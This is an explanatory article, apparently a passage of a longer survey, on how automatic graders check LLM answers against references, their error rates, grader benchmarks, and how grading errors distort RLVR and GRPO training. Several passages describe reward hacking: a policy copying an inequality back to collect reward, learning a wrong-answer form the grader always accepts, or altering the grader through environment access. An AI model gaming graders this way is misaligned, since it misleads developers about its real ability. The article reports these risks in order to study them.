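# How well automatic graders judge answers against a reference, and what their errors do to training and evaluation

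## What a reference-based grader does and how it can be wrong

A reference-based grader is a program that decides whether an answer is correct by comparing it with a reference, which is the answer, worked solution or marking scheme that came with the question. It takes the question, the model's response and the reference, and returns "correct" or "incorrect". Language models produce free text, and paying people to grade ten thousand responses would cost too much, so a program does the grading. Most of the research on these graders concerns mathematics, where a problem usually ends in one short answer that code can compare with the reference.

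Researchers average a grader's verdicts over a set of questions to get a benchmark score, and they also use the verdicts in training as the reward that determines which responses a model will produce more often. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, an audit of four widely used maths checkers, Xin (2026) points out that the same programs do both jobs and that researchers rarely examine them.

### One answer, step by step

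Suppose a question asks for the probability that two dice add up to a multiple of three, and the reference is 1/3. A model counts 12 favourable outcomes among 36 and ends its response with "the probability is 12/36". This answer is correct, but a checker can mark it wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same two fractions as its example of this error.

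Whether a checker does so depends on how it gets from the response to a verdict. The documentation of Hugging Face's *Math-Verify*, an open-source checker, describes the usual steps. The program first has to extract the answer from a response that may run to several pages and, in this case, contains many other 12s and 36s. Math-Verify searches the text with a list of patterns, from the most specific answer formats to the loosest, and if a pattern matches several times, it tries the last match first.

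The program then normalises the answer. It strips out typesetting commands, stray spaces, full stops and units, repairs some malformed notation, and converts what remains into an expression that SymPy, a Python library for symbolic algebra, can handle. For training, Hugging Face recommends settings that leave malformed operators unrepaired, because rewarding answers with broken notation would not teach the model to stop writing it.

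The grader then tests whether the two answers are equivalent. Math-Verify first compares them as strings, then by algebraic structure, then as numbers within a set precision, and then by subtracting one from the other and simplifying. For example, "12/36" and "1/3" are different strings, but subtracting one from the other gives zero, so the verdict is "correct". A checker that only compares strings returns "incorrect", and such checkers are still in use. The reward function for competition mathematics in PyTorch's reinforcement-learning library tests symbolic equivalence if Math-Verify is installed, and otherwise compares strings after removing the outer spaces. The same training script can therefore reward 12/36 on one machine and not on another.

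Algebra does not help a checker match answers given in different units. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, give the example of "180 minutes" and "3 hours". Here the checker extracts the answer correctly, and the error comes from normalisation. Math-Verify's documentation lists converting "10 cm" to "10" as a feature. A checker that treats time in the same way would compare 180 with 3 and reject a correct answer. If the reference is "3 hours", it would also accept "3 minutes", since both reduce to 3. A checker that keeps the units and refuses to match across them would correctly reject "3 minutes" but would still reject "180 minutes". To get both cases right, it needs a table of unit conversions.

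Loosening the test can also cause errors. A checker can accept 0.333333 for 1/3 only if it tolerates small numerical differences, and one checker in Xin's audit tolerates a relative difference of one part in ten thousand. It therefore accepts 10,001 when the reference is 10,000, which is wrong in a counting problem. Math-Verify is deliberately stricter in one case. It accepts the interval (1, 2) when the reference is the inequality 1 < x < 2, but by default it rejects the inequality when the reference is the interval, although the two mean the same thing. Hugging Face explains that a model told to solve an inequality could otherwise copy it back and collect the reward. This would be reward hacking, in which a model in training earns reward through a grader's errors instead of by answering correctly.

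Sometimes a checker returns no verdict because its parser crashes on an unfamiliar expression or the algebra exceeds a time limit. Xin counts these failures separately from rejections. If they were counted as rejections, a checker that crashed on every wrong answer would appear never to accept a wrong answer.

### Kinds of grader

Such a program is a rule-based checker. It extracts the final answer, normalises it and tests whether it equals the reference. The rules take little compute and produce the same result every time, but someone has to write each one, and Huang and colleagues note that even careful rule sets miss equivalences that depend on context, such as 0.5π and 90° in a geometry problem.

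An LLM judge is a general language model that is given the question, the reference and the response, and prompted to judge whether the response agrees with the reference. It can match 180 minutes with 3 hours without a conversion table. A trained verifier is a model fine-tuned for this one task. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) divides model-based graders into the same two types. Trained verifiers come in two designs. A generative verifier writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, while a discriminative one gives the verdict directly. The written reasoning is one more thing that text in the response can influence.

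A hybrid grader runs a rule-based checker first and sends only the answers it rejects to a model for a second verdict. Huang and colleagues built theirs this way to keep the reliability of the rules while recovering equivalent answers that the rules miss. The model can accept a correct answer that the rules rejected, but it can't catch a wrong answer that the rules accepted, because it never receives one. It can also add errors by accepting wrong answers that the rules rejected.

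All of these differ from the reward models that developers have long used to train chat assistants, which score a response without a reference. Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VerifyBench*, write the reference-free score as R(q, r) and the reference-based score as R(q, gt, r), where q is the question, r the response and gt the reference, or "ground truth". The two kinds need different tests. Scores from a reference-free model have no fixed scale, so researchers give it two responses to the same question, one better than the other, and count how often it scores the better one higher. They give a reference-based grader one response at a time and count how often its verdict matches a label.

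Good results on the first test are only weak evidence of good results on the second. A model that gives 0.9 to every correct response and 0.8 to every wrong one ranks each pair perfectly, but with a pass mark of 0.5 it would accept every response. Judges also depend heavily on the reference. When Yan and colleagues removed it from the prompts of twelve LLM judges, eleven became less accurate, by between 5.6 and 19 percentage points. Without the reference, a judge has to solve the problem itself before it can grade a response.

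### Where an error can enter

The old checker of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, made mistakes in extracting, parsing and comparing answers, according to Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025). It looked for a sentence that began "Final answer is", so it extracted nothing from a response that concluded "he has 5 cars", with the 5 in a LaTeX box, and the model got no credit. Another response used the prescribed sentence to give the equation 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0, but the parser reduced it to 0. If the parser had reduced the reference in the same way, any equation ending in "= 0" would have passed. The checker also made comparison errors, such as treating 1/3 and 0.333333 as different.

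Even newer checkers have trouble with responses that split an answer across several places. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) includes a problem whose reference is a list of ten integers. The response gives all ten, but in two boxes of five. One of three rule-based checkers accepts it, and the other two reject it.

Other errors arise before grading starts. A question may be ambiguous. If it asks how long a journey takes without specifying a unit, and the reference is just "3", then "180" is neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. Instructions can also change what counts as correct. If the dice question had asked for a fraction in lowest terms, it would arguably be right to reject 12/36, but a checker that receives only the two answers has no access to that instruction.

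The reference may be wrong or incomplete. Suppose a question asks for all solutions of x² = 9 and the reference lists only 3. A grader that follows the reference will reject "3 and −3" and accept "3". Both verdicts are wrong, even though the grader compared the answers with the reference correctly. This is reference error rather than grader error, and a better grader would not fix it.

Studies of graders can easily miss the distinction between grader errors and reference errors. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o label each response by whether it agreed with the target answer, and Yan and colleagues define correctness relative to the provided reference. These labels are useful for isolating the grader's errors, but they don't count errors in the reference, which also harm benchmark scores and training runs.

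In their survey *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) add another source of error that arises only in training, where a model with enough access to its environment may alter the grader. They also note that what counts as an error depends on what the reward is for. Accepting a correct final answer reached through faulty steps is an error if the developer wants sound reasoning, but not if only the final answer matters.

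### Counting the errors

Four counts are enough to define the usual measures. Take an invented grader and 1,000 responses, of which 600 are truly correct.

| | Grader accepts | Grader rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response is correct | 510 (true positives) | 90 (false negatives) | 600 |
| Response is wrong | 20 (false positives) | 380 (true negatives) | 400 |
| Total | 530 | 470 | 1,000 |

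"Positive" here means that the grader accepts the answer. Rejecting 12/36 is therefore a false negative, and accepting 10,001 for 10,000 is a false positive. Some writers instead treat the grader as a detector of mistakes, so a positive is a mistake found and rejecting 12/36 is a false positive. Readers need to check which convention each paper follows before comparing figures from two papers.

The false-negative rate is the share of correct responses that the grader rejects, here 90 of 600, or 15%. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong responses that it accepts, here 20 of 400, or 5%. Recall is the share of correct responses that it accepts, here 510 of 600, or 85%. It always equals one minus the false-negative rate. Precision is the share of accepted responses that are correct, here 510 of 530, or about 96%.

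Precision depends on the model under test as well as on the grader. If a weak model gets only 100 of 1,000 responses right, the same grader, at the same error rates, accepts 85 correct responses and 45 wrong ones, and precision drops to 65%. Readers therefore need to know how many of the responses were correct to interpret a report of "99% precision".

The share of *rejected* responses that were correct is a third quantity, and it is often mistaken for the false-negative rate. In the table it is 90 of 470, or 19%, while the false-negative rate is 15%. Cai and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which more than 38% of the responses that a rule-based system had marked incorrect were in fact correct. That is a share of rejections, but their opening figure presents 38% as a rate of false negatives, and Xin repeats it as a false-negative rate. The two can differ greatly when a model gets nearly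 everything right, because most rejections may then be mistaken even though the grader rejects very few correct answers.

Youden's J combines the two error rates as J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate. For the invented grader, it is 1 − 0.05 − 0.15 = 0.80. This equals the rate at which the grader accepts correct responses (85%) minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones (5%). A perfect grader has a J of 1. A grader that accepts everything or tosses a coin has a J of 0, because its verdicts carry no information about correctness. If J is negative, the grader is more likely to accept a wrong response than a correct one.

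J also links a model's true score to its measured score:

measured score = false-positive rate + J × true score

The strong model in the example has a true score of 60% and a measured score of 0.05 + 0.80 × 0.60 = 53%. The weak model has a true score of 10% and a measured score of 13%. The same grader, with the same error rates, therefore understates the strong model's score, overstates the weak model's, and shrinks the gap between them from 50 points to 40. Cai and colleagues derive the same relation for the expected reward of a single response, and the factor J also appears in the mathematics of training.

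The formula assumes that error rates are the same for every model. This is often untrue of real graders, because their errors depend on the form of the answer. An error is random if it depends only on whether the response is actually correct, and systematic if it depends on some feature of the question or response, such as its format. For example, a checker that rejects every unreduced fraction makes a systematic error. Its false-negative rate will be high for a model that often writes fractions like 12/36 and zero for one that always reduces them.

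### From verdict to reward

*Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a family of openly released models, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", or RLVR. The method keeps the training setup of earlier reinforcement learning from human feedback but replaces the learned reward model with a function that checks the answer, in practice a grader. For each question, the model being trained, called the policy, samples several responses, called rollouts. The grader gives each rollout a reward of 1 or 0, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make rewarded responses more likely.

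GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the algorithm that DeepSeek used for its R1 reasoning model, does not use the raw reward. It asks how each rollout did compared with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

A positive advantage makes every token of that rollout more likely, and a negative one makes every token less likely.

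Suppose that in a group of four answers, A and B are correct and C and D are wrong. With a faultless grader, the mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5. If the grader rejects B, perhaps because A has 1/3 and B has 12/36, the mean falls to 0.25 and the standard deviation to 0.433.

| Rollout | True reward | Advantage | Reward with B rejected | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct | 1 | +1.00 | 1 | +1.73 |
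| B, correct | 1 | +1.00 | 0 | −0.58 |
| C, wrong | 0 | −1.00 | 0 | −0.58 |
| D, wrong | 0 | −1.00 | 0 | −0.58 |

The change in B's reward has altered every advantage in the group. B now has the same advantage as the two wrong answers, C and D, so training pushes the policy away from a sound solution. Training also reinforces A more strongly than it would have, although A itself is unchanged, and penalizes C and D less. Because A and B differ only in how they write the fraction, the update partly reinforces reducing fractions.

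These figures use the population formula for the standard deviation, which divides by the group size. *OR Else* (2026) lists the choice of formula among the things that affect the estimate. Dividing by one less than the group size gives ±0.87 without the error, and +1.50 and −0.50 with it, so the signs don't change.

Grading errors matter most when nearly all rollouts in a group get the same verdict. Suppose only one of four rollouts is correct. With a faultless grader, its advantage would be +1.73. If the grader rejects it, all four rewards and advantages are 0, and the policy learns nothing from the question. If no rollout is correct and the grader accepts one, that wrong answer gets an advantage of +1.73, whereas a faultless grader would have produced no update. Dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the effect of these lone verdicts, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from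 Human Feedback* (2025) discusses as a bias towards questions whose rollouts mostly share one outcome. Some later variants of GRPO drop the division. In the earlier group of four, B's advantage would then go from +0.50 to −0.25, which is a smaller change but still gives a correct answer a negative advantage.

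## Benchmarks of graders labelled by people

Question-answering researchers compared automatic verdicts with human ones before reasoning models existed. Their usual metric was exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if its text matches a reference answer after light clean-up. Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *Tomayto, Tomahto*, asked people whether answers were equivalent to the reference, and found that exact match rejected many answers that people accepted. Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, had people re-grade the output of question-answering systems and found that the same error had understated the systems' scores. Four more recent benchmarks also use human labels to test graders of mathematics, science and reasoning.

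### Building VerifyBench

Yan and colleagues designed VerifyBench to resemble grading in reinforcement learning. They collected questions and references from 41 sources in mathematics, logic and general reasoning. Llama-3.3-70B, a general language model from Meta, sorted the questions into four answer types: numbers, mathematical expressions, multiple-choice selections and strings of ordinary text. The team dropped proofs and open-ended questions, which fit none of these types, and drew 2,000 questions of each type. Twenty-two models answered all 8,000 questions once, which gave 176,000 responses.

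That was too many responses for people to label, so Llama-3.3-70B gave each one a provisional verdict. For each question, the team picked two responses that Llama had accepted and two that it had rejected. At least two annotators checked the question's answer type and whether the four responses were correct, and one of two doctoral students settled any disagreement. Annotators could skip responses they were unsure about, and the team dropped any question that an annotator marked unsuitable. Annotators also saw the provisional verdict on screen, which may have biased some labels towards it.

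From the labelled questions, the team kept 250 of each type, each with one correct and one wrong response. VerifyBench therefore has 1,000 correct and 1,000 wrong responses. Because the two classes are equal, accuracy (the share of verdicts that match the labels) depends only on Youden's J:

accuracy = (1 + J) ÷ 2

A grader that accepts everything scores 50%, and so does one that rejects everything. An accuracy of 95% means a J of 0.90.

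For VerifyBench-Hard, Yan and colleagues started with about 1.45 million responses from 18 open models and had Llama-3.3-70B, Llama-4-Scout, Qwen2.5-72B, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3-32B grade them. They kept only the responses on which these five judges split three to two, sampled 2,000 of them across subjects and sources, and had people label the sample, this time without seeing a provisional verdict. After the team removed unsuitable items, 1,000 responses remained, 291 correct and 709 wrong. Yan and colleagues attribute the imbalance to larger models' tendency to accept wrong answers.

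### Results by grader and answer type

Yan and colleagues tested a rule-based checker (Math-Verify), 21 LLM judges and several trained verifiers. Most of the trained verifiers came from two other groups, which have also published their own benchmarks. Chen, Yu and colleagues (*xVerify*, 2025) fine-tuned models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters to grade answers. Liu, Liu and colleagues (*CompassVerifier*, 2025) did the same with models of 3, 7 and 32 billion. The table gives the accuracy of eight graders, in per cent.

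| Grader | Numbers | Expressions | Multiple choice | Text | VerifyBench, all | VerifyBench-Hard, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify (rules) | 85.6 | 75.6 | 55.0 | 51.6 | 67.0 | 76.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B (judge) | 65.8 | 63.6 | 56.8 | 57.6 | 61.0 | 33.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B (judge) | 83.2 | 81.0 | 80.6 | 79.6 | 81.1 | 51.5 |
| GPT-4o (judge) | 94.8 | 90.2 | 96.8 | 90.8 | 93.2 | 72.6 |
| Qwen3-32B (judge) | 97.6 | 94.0 | 99.0 | 92.6 | 95.8 | 71.8 |
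| gpt-oss-120b (judge) | 98.0 | 94.8 | 99.2 | 91.4 | 95.9 | 87.9 |
| xVerify-0.5B (trained) | 79.6 | 74.4 | 88.8 | 87.2 | 82.5 | 78.1 |
| CompassVerifier-32B (trained) | 94.2 | 89.8 | 96.8 | 89.4 | 92.6 | 87.9 |

On the balanced set, Math-Verify is useful for numbers and expressions, which Hugging Face built it to compare, but nearly useless for ordinary text, where its accuracy of 51.6% corresponds to a J of 0.03. The best judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, has a J of 0.92 over the whole set and made 83 mistakes in 2,000 verdicts. Judges have to be large enough to be useful. The one-billion-parameter Llama-3.2-1B scored 44.2%, which is worse than chance, although a model this small may also fail to write its verdict in the required format.

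Llama-3.3-70B scored 83.3%, below the 92.4% of Qwen2.5-72B, a model of similar size. The sampling probably explains part of this gap, because the team drew half of the candidates from responses that Llama had rejected. On an easy question, nearly all responses are correct, so a large share of the few that Llama rejects are wrongly rejected. The benchmark therefore contains more of Llama's mistakes than a sample of ordinary responses would.

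Accuracy on VerifyBench also doesn't distinguish false negatives from false positives, and Yan and colleagues publish only the accuracy. If all 83 of gpt-oss-120b's mistakes were false negatives, it would reject 8.3% of correct responses, and a model with a true score of 60% would score 55%. If they were all false positives, the same model would score 63%.

Yan and colleagues divided the four answer types into 18 subtypes. GPT-4o scored 94.8% on numbers overall, but 87.1% when the answer consisted of several numbers in no particular order. Judges often rejected responses that listed the right values in a different order from the reference. Among expressions, GPT-4o scored 84.6% on formulas and 78.1% on equations, against 94.5% on intervals and matrices. A formula or equation can be written in many ways, and judges tended to reject an unsimplified one without checking whether it was equivalent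 to the reference. GPT-4o also scored lower on text that had to match the reference in meaning (85.3%) than on text that had to contain a particular word or phrase (93.3%), and it did worse on multiple-choice questions with more than one right option than on those with only one.

These subtypes are small. The percentages imply that GPT-4o misjudged 8 of 62 responses with several numbers and 14 of 64 equations, so a difference of two or three points between subtypes amounts to one or two verdicts. The drop for equations is too large to be due to chance on a few items, and Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B also did worse on equations than on expressions in general.

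A few of the recorded mistakes may be errors in the labels. Yan and colleagues print four verdicts that they count as failures by a gpt-oss judge. In one, on the eccentricity of a hyperbola, the judge accepted a response that the annotators had labelled wrong, because it found the response's bound, √((3 + √5)/2), equal to the bound of (1 + √5)/2 that it took from the reference. The judge appears to have been right, since both expressions square to (3 + √5)/2 and working through the problem gives the same bound.

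In two other printed cases, the label depends on how lenient one is. One question asks for the difference between the five apples a child picks and the six left on the tree. The reference is 1 and the response is −1, which the annotators accepted and the judge did not. Another question asks what colour Lily is, and the reference is "yellow". The response says that Lily may be yellow but that the text doesn't state it, and the annotators accepted that too. Such labels matter more as graders improve. If 1% of VerifyBench's labels were wrong, or 20 labels, and a judge with 83 recorded mistakes had graded all 20 of those answers correctly, the wrong labels would account for nearly a quarter of its recorded mistakes.

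When Yan and colleagues withheld the reference, Qwen3-235B-A22B's score fell from 93.8% to 80.2%. Qwen3-1.7B, a model less than a hundredth the size, scored slightly higher than that (81.1%) with the reference. Only Llama-3.2-1B lost nothing, and its verdicts were uninformative even with the reference. Reward models that never use a reference did no better, and the best one ranked the correct response above the wrong one for 78% of the questions.

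### What a score on VerifyBench-Hard means

Yan and colleagues write that the highest accuracy on VerifyBench-Hard is 72.4%, but their results table lists 87.9% for both gpt-oss-120b and CompassVerifier-32B. The 72.4% is the score of Qwen3-4B, a small judge. Their statement may date from a version of the paper without the stronger graders.

The accuracies also need a baseline. Since 709 of the 1,000 responses are wrong, a program that rejects every response without reading it scores 70.9%. GPT-4o's 72.6% is less than two points above that. This doesn't mean that GPT-4o's verdicts are uninformative, because accuracy depends on the share of correct responses in the set as well as on the grader's error rates:

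accuracy = share correct × (1 − false-negative rate) + share wrong × (1 − false-positive rate)

A strict grader that never accepts a wrong response but rejects 66% of the correct ones would score 67% on VerifyBench and 81% on VerifyBench-Hard. A lenient grader that accepts every correct response and 66% of the wrong ones would also score 67% on VerifyBench, but only 53% on VerifyBench-Hard. Both have a J of 0.34, so VerifyBench-Hard favours strict graders. This can explain why Math-Verify scores higher on the hard set (76.0%) than on the ordinary one (67.0%), while every judge scores lower on the hard set.

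For the weakest judges, the class counts show the direction of the errors. Llama-4-Scout scored 48.5%, so it gave 515 wrong verdicts. The set has only 291 correct responses, so at most 291 of those verdicts can be false negatives. At least 224 are therefore false positives, which means it accepted at least 32% of the wrong responses.

Llama-4-Scout is also one of the five judges whose disagreement determined which responses entered the set. When five judges split three to two on a response, at most three of them are right, so their average accuracy at selection could not exceed 60%, however good they were. Their published scores average 60.6%, so some of their verdicts must have changed between selection and scoring. The same five average 91.1% on VerifyBench, and the way the items were chosen nearly guaranteed that they would score about 30 points lower on this set.

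Judges from outside this group fell less. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, went from 95.2% to 86.6%, and gpt-oss-120b from 95.9% to 87.9%. But Qwen3-8B, which is closely related to two of the selecting judges, dropped from 94.0% to 70.9%, and Qwen3-4B scored slightly higher than Qwen3-32B, a model eight times its size. Models in the same family probably make similar mistakes, so items chosen because Qwen and Llama models disagreed on them are harder for other models in those families. GPT-4o is in neither family but still lost 20 points, which suggests that many of the items are hard for other judges too. VerifyBench-Hard is therefore a reasonable source of difficult cases, but a poor basis for ranking the selecting models against others.

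### VerifierBench and the direction of errors

Liu and colleagues also selected responses that automatic graders disagreed on when they built VerifierBench, the benchmark published with CompassVerifier. They collected more than 1.3 million responses from 53 models to questions in mathematics, science, general knowledge and reasoning. Three Qwen2.5 models graded each response without writing out any reasoning, and the team discarded the responses on which all three agreed. DeepSeek-V3 then graded the rest several times with different prompts. The team added the responses on which its verdicts agreed to CompassVerifier's training data, and people labelled about 5,000 of those on which its verdicts differed. The final test set has 2,817 responses.

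Annotators marked 1,092 responses as correct, 1,526 as incorrect and 199 as invalid. A response is invalid if it breaks off, repeats itself endlessly or refuses to answer, or if its question or reference is faulty. Liu and colleagues count invalid responses as incorrect in their main results, so a grader that rejected every response would be right 61% of the time.

They report accuracy together with F1, a measure that combines precision and recall and ignores correct rejections:

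F1 = 2 × correct responses accepted ÷ (2 × correct responses accepted + all errors)

A grader that rejects everything has an F1 of zero, whatever its accuracy. Accuracy and F1 can also be used together to calculate the error rates. Accuracy gives the total number of errors, and F1 then gives the number of correct responses the grader accepted. Subtracting that number from the 1,092 correct responses in the set gives the false negatives, and the remaining errors are false positives. The error rates below come from doing this calculation for each of the four subject areas and adding up the results. Accuracy is the published average over those areas.

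| Grader | Accuracy | False-negative rate | False-positive rate | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.9% | 57% | 33% | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.0% | 20% | 50% | 0.30 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.1% | 32% | 16% | 0.52 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.1% | 40% | 8% | 0.52 |
| xVerify-8B | 80.8% | 38% | 11% | 0.51 |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 90.8% | 10% | 10% | 0.80 |

Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B are three points apart in accuracy, but they err in opposite directions, and Qwen3-30B-A3B has more than three times the J of Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 have the same J, but GPT-4.1 is much stricter. It rejected about 440 correct responses and accepted about 130 incorrect ones.

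Liu and colleagues noticed during annotation that most disputed responses were wrong, and suggest that LLM judges may lean towards false positives. Yan and colleagues say something similar about larger models. On VerifierBench, however, GPT-4.1 leaned towards false negatives. The prompt may be part of the reason, since Liu and colleagues made every judge in this test answer immediately, without written reasoning. GPT-4.1 had an F1 of 91% on multiple-choice questions but 23% on formulas, where a judge often has to do algebra to see that two answers are equal. CompassVerifier-32B had 71% on formulas under the same restriction, so training can evidently teach a model to recognise many equivalent forms without writing out its reasoning.

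CompassVerifier had an advantage in this comparison. Its training data came from the same collection of responses as the test set, though without overlap. Liu and colleagues also generated training examples from the error patterns their annotators had identified. VerifyBench is the fairer test, and there CompassVerifier scored a few points below the best general judges.

### VAR and the classes inside it

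Chen and colleagues built the VAR dataset (Verify Answer for Reasoning) to train and test xVerify. Nineteen models gave 191,600 responses to questions from 24 datasets. The team drew a training set, a test set and a "generalization" set from these responses. The generalization set uses seven datasets that appear in neither of the other sets, and includes responses from four models absent from the training set. GPT-4o labelled every response twice, with different prompts. People then checked every item in the test and generalization sets, but in the training set they checked only the harder mathematics items and those on which GPT-4o's two labels differed. Finally, the team added reworded and reformatted versions of items, bringing the test set to 6,122 items and the generalization set to 6,468.

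Unlike VerifierBench and VerifyBench-Hard, VAR keeps the responses that graders find easy, so scores on it are high. On the generalization set, xVerify-0.5B was right 95.5% of the time, xVerify-14B 96.7%, and GPT-4o, used as a judge, 96.2%. Letting GPT-4o reason before its verdict cost one and a half times as much. It raised accuracy on the test set from 96.4% to 97.0% but slightly lowered it on the generalization set. GPT-4o also helped produce the labels, so it may have an advantage here over judges from other companies.

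Chen and colleagues also ran six rule-based checkers, and the results show that accuracy can mislead when one class dominates. On classification questions, such as whether a product review is positive or negative, Math-Verify had an accuracy of 29.7% on the test set and an F1 of zero, because it accepted none of the correct responses. Its accuracy equals the share of responses that were wrong, so about 70% were correct.

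Most responses to the mathematics questions in the generalization set were wrong, so a grader could reject most of the correct ones and still have a high accuracy. The checker in the UltraEval framework had an accuracy of 78.4% but an F1 of only 13.6%, because it accepted few of the correct answers. GPT-4o had an accuracy of 94.8% and an F1 of 87.9%, so the gap between the two graders was much wider in F1. Math-Verify also failed to recognise most correct answers to the classification questions, but its accuracy there was far lower because a larger share of the responses were correct.

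### A second VerifyBench

*VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to Yan and colleagues' benchmark of the same name, contains 3,989 questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, at the level of university courses or academic competitions. One reasoning model, QwQ-32B, answered all of them, in responses that average 4,553 tokens. Two annotators labelled each response, and another person reviewed the labels. According to the published statistics, 45% of the responses are correct, and the annotators' agreement scores range from 0.88 to 0.92. If these scores are plain rates of agreement, the two annotators disagreed on about one response in ten, roughly as often as the best graders in the study disagreed with the final labels.

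Li and colleagues gave graders either the full response or only the boxed final answer, and let them write either 8 tokens or about 4,000. With 8 tokens, judges that reason before answering, such as the Qwen3 models, never reached a verdict. Of the general judges that did, the best was 85.3% accurate on full responses, while xVerify models scored between 88.8% and 91.0%.

With 4,000 tokens, the gap closed. Qwen3-14B reached an accuracy of 91.1% and accepted 93.7% of the correct responses, compared with 90.9% and 88.7% for xVerify-9B. A general model was therefore slightly more accurate in this setting, although Li and colleagues conclude that trained verifiers consistently lead in accuracy. Qwen3-14B got these results with the prompt written for xVerify, which Li and colleagues gave to every grader.

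The share of correct responses differs greatly between subjects and has to be inferred from the results. The published recall figures fit 876 correct responses out of about 1,000 in physics, but only 362 out of about 1,000 in mathematics. Accepting every physics response would therefore score about 88%, which makes xVerify-9B's 94.0% less impressive than it looks. The same counts give error rates for mathematics, where xVerify-9B, a trained verifier, accepted 65% of the correct responses and about 7% of the wrong ones, while Qwen3-14B, a general model, accepted 80% and about 12%. xVerify-9B was stricter, but Qwen3-14B was more informative, with a J of about 0.69 against 0.58.

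### Trained verifiers against general models

In all four studies, small models graded much better when trained for the task. CompassVerifier-7B scored 87.5% on VerifierBench, compared with 57.9% for Qwen2.5-7B, a general model of the same family and size. On Yan and colleagues' VerifyBench, xVerify-0.5B was slightly more accurate than Qwen3-1.7B, a judge more than three times its size. In Li and colleagues' tests with full responses and long output, xVerify-0.5B beat Qwen2.5-32B by seven points. Small graders use less compute, which matters because a training run may need millions of verdicts.

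Most of these benchmarks also show that a strong general model can match trained verifiers if it is allowed to reason first. On Yan and colleagues' VerifyBench, where judges wrote an analysis before the verdict, Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-120b scored about three points higher than CompassVerifier-32B. Li and colleagues found the two kinds of grader nearly equal, and on the VAR test set, GPT-4o with reasoning came within 0.6 points of the best xVerify model. The trained verifier clearly won on VerifierBench, but Liu and colleagues did not let the general judges reason. Reasoning does not always improve verdicts, however. GPT-4o did slightly worse with it on the VAR generalization set.

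The choice of prompt complicates any ranking of graders. When Liu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-72B on VerifyBench-Hard, it scored 78.5% with their own short prompt and about 63% with the VerifyBench prompt supplied by Yan and colleagues, who had measured 62.4% themselves. That difference is larger than the gap between many pairs of graders. Trained verifiers can be even more sensitive to the prompt. XVerify and a verifier from Tencent failed to follow the VerifyBench prompt at all, so Liu and colleagues could score them only with the prompts used in their training. CompassVerifier, which was trained on many rewordings of its prompt, scored at least 86% with either prompt.

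XVerify-0.5B does best on its makers' own benchmark, the VAR generalization set, where it judged 95.5% of items correctly. It was right on 88.6% of Li and colleagues' items with full responses and long output, 82.5% of VerifyBench and 79.8% of VerifierBench. Harder items explain much of the decline on VerifierBench, but not the decline on VerifyBench, where ordinary judges score above 90%. Differences in what the annotators were told to accept may explain some of the decline.

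Those instructions conflict in places. If a question asks for a fraction in lowest terms and the response gives 12/36 instead of 1/3, Liu and colleagues label the response incorrect, but Yan and colleagues prompted their judges to ignore the form of an answer as long as it was equivalent to the reference. When a long response broke off after stating a clear answer, Chen and colleagues' annotators used that answer, whereas Liu and colleagues treat a clearly truncated response as invalid. VAR required names, places and dates to match the reference string strictly, while Li and colleagues accepted common, technical and Latin names for the same organism. Each rule is defensible for some purpose, but a verifier trained under one set of rules will lose points under another, and making it better at mathematics won't fix this.

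### What a fixed set leaves out

VerifyBench-Hard and VerifierBench exclude any wrong answer accepted by all the judges used for selection. The researchers discarded such answers as easy cases before any person checked them. These shared mistakes cause the most trouble for anyone who hopes to catch one judge's errors by using another. The balanced VerifyBench avoids this filter because its annotators also labelled responses that Llama-3.3-70B had confidently accepted, but it has only 1,000 wrong responses in which to find such cases.

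The benchmarks also lack the difficult questions that annotators set aside. Yan and colleagues excluded proofs. Liu and colleagues excluded proofs, open-ended problems and numerical answers with no clear rounding tolerance. These exclusions make the labels cleaner, but graders in real evaluations have to judge such questions too, so an error rate measured without them is likely to be too low for the original mixture. A rate measured on a set chosen for disagreement is too high. To estimate how often a grader errs in practice, researchers have to label a random sample of the responses it actually receives.

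A training run also changes the responses. The models that wrote the benchmark responses were not being rewarded by the grader under test, and most of their mistakes came from trying to answer the question. A policy in training earns reward for any response the grader accepts. If one wrong response in ten thousand takes a form that the grader always accepts, a benchmark of 2,000 items will probably contain no example of it, but a policy that samples millions of rollouts can find the form and learn to produce it every time. The false-positive rate would then rise during the run even though the grader had not changed. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks can't detect reward hacking, and they trained policies with several of the graders as a separate test.

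## Long answers: graders compared with human examiners

When the reference is a worked solution or a marking scheme, the grader has to give a mark. A proof in the US mathematical olympiad, for example, earns between 0 and 7 points, and a flawed or unfinished proof can earn some of them for intermediate steps listed in the marking scheme. The grader has to find the steps in the answer, check them, and decide how much an early mistake should lower the marks for later steps.

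A good answer may also differ completely from the reference. In *QEDBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of university-level proofs, the researchers told expert markers to give full credit to any complete proof, whatever its approach. But *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) reports that an LLM grader sometimes marked students down because their approach differed from the instructor's solution.

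Researchers test these graders against human examiners, who also disagree with each other. A grader's measured error therefore includes some of the examiners' own errors.

### Measuring agreement on a mark

Suppose an examiner gives five answers 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 marks out of 7, and three invented graders mark the same answers.

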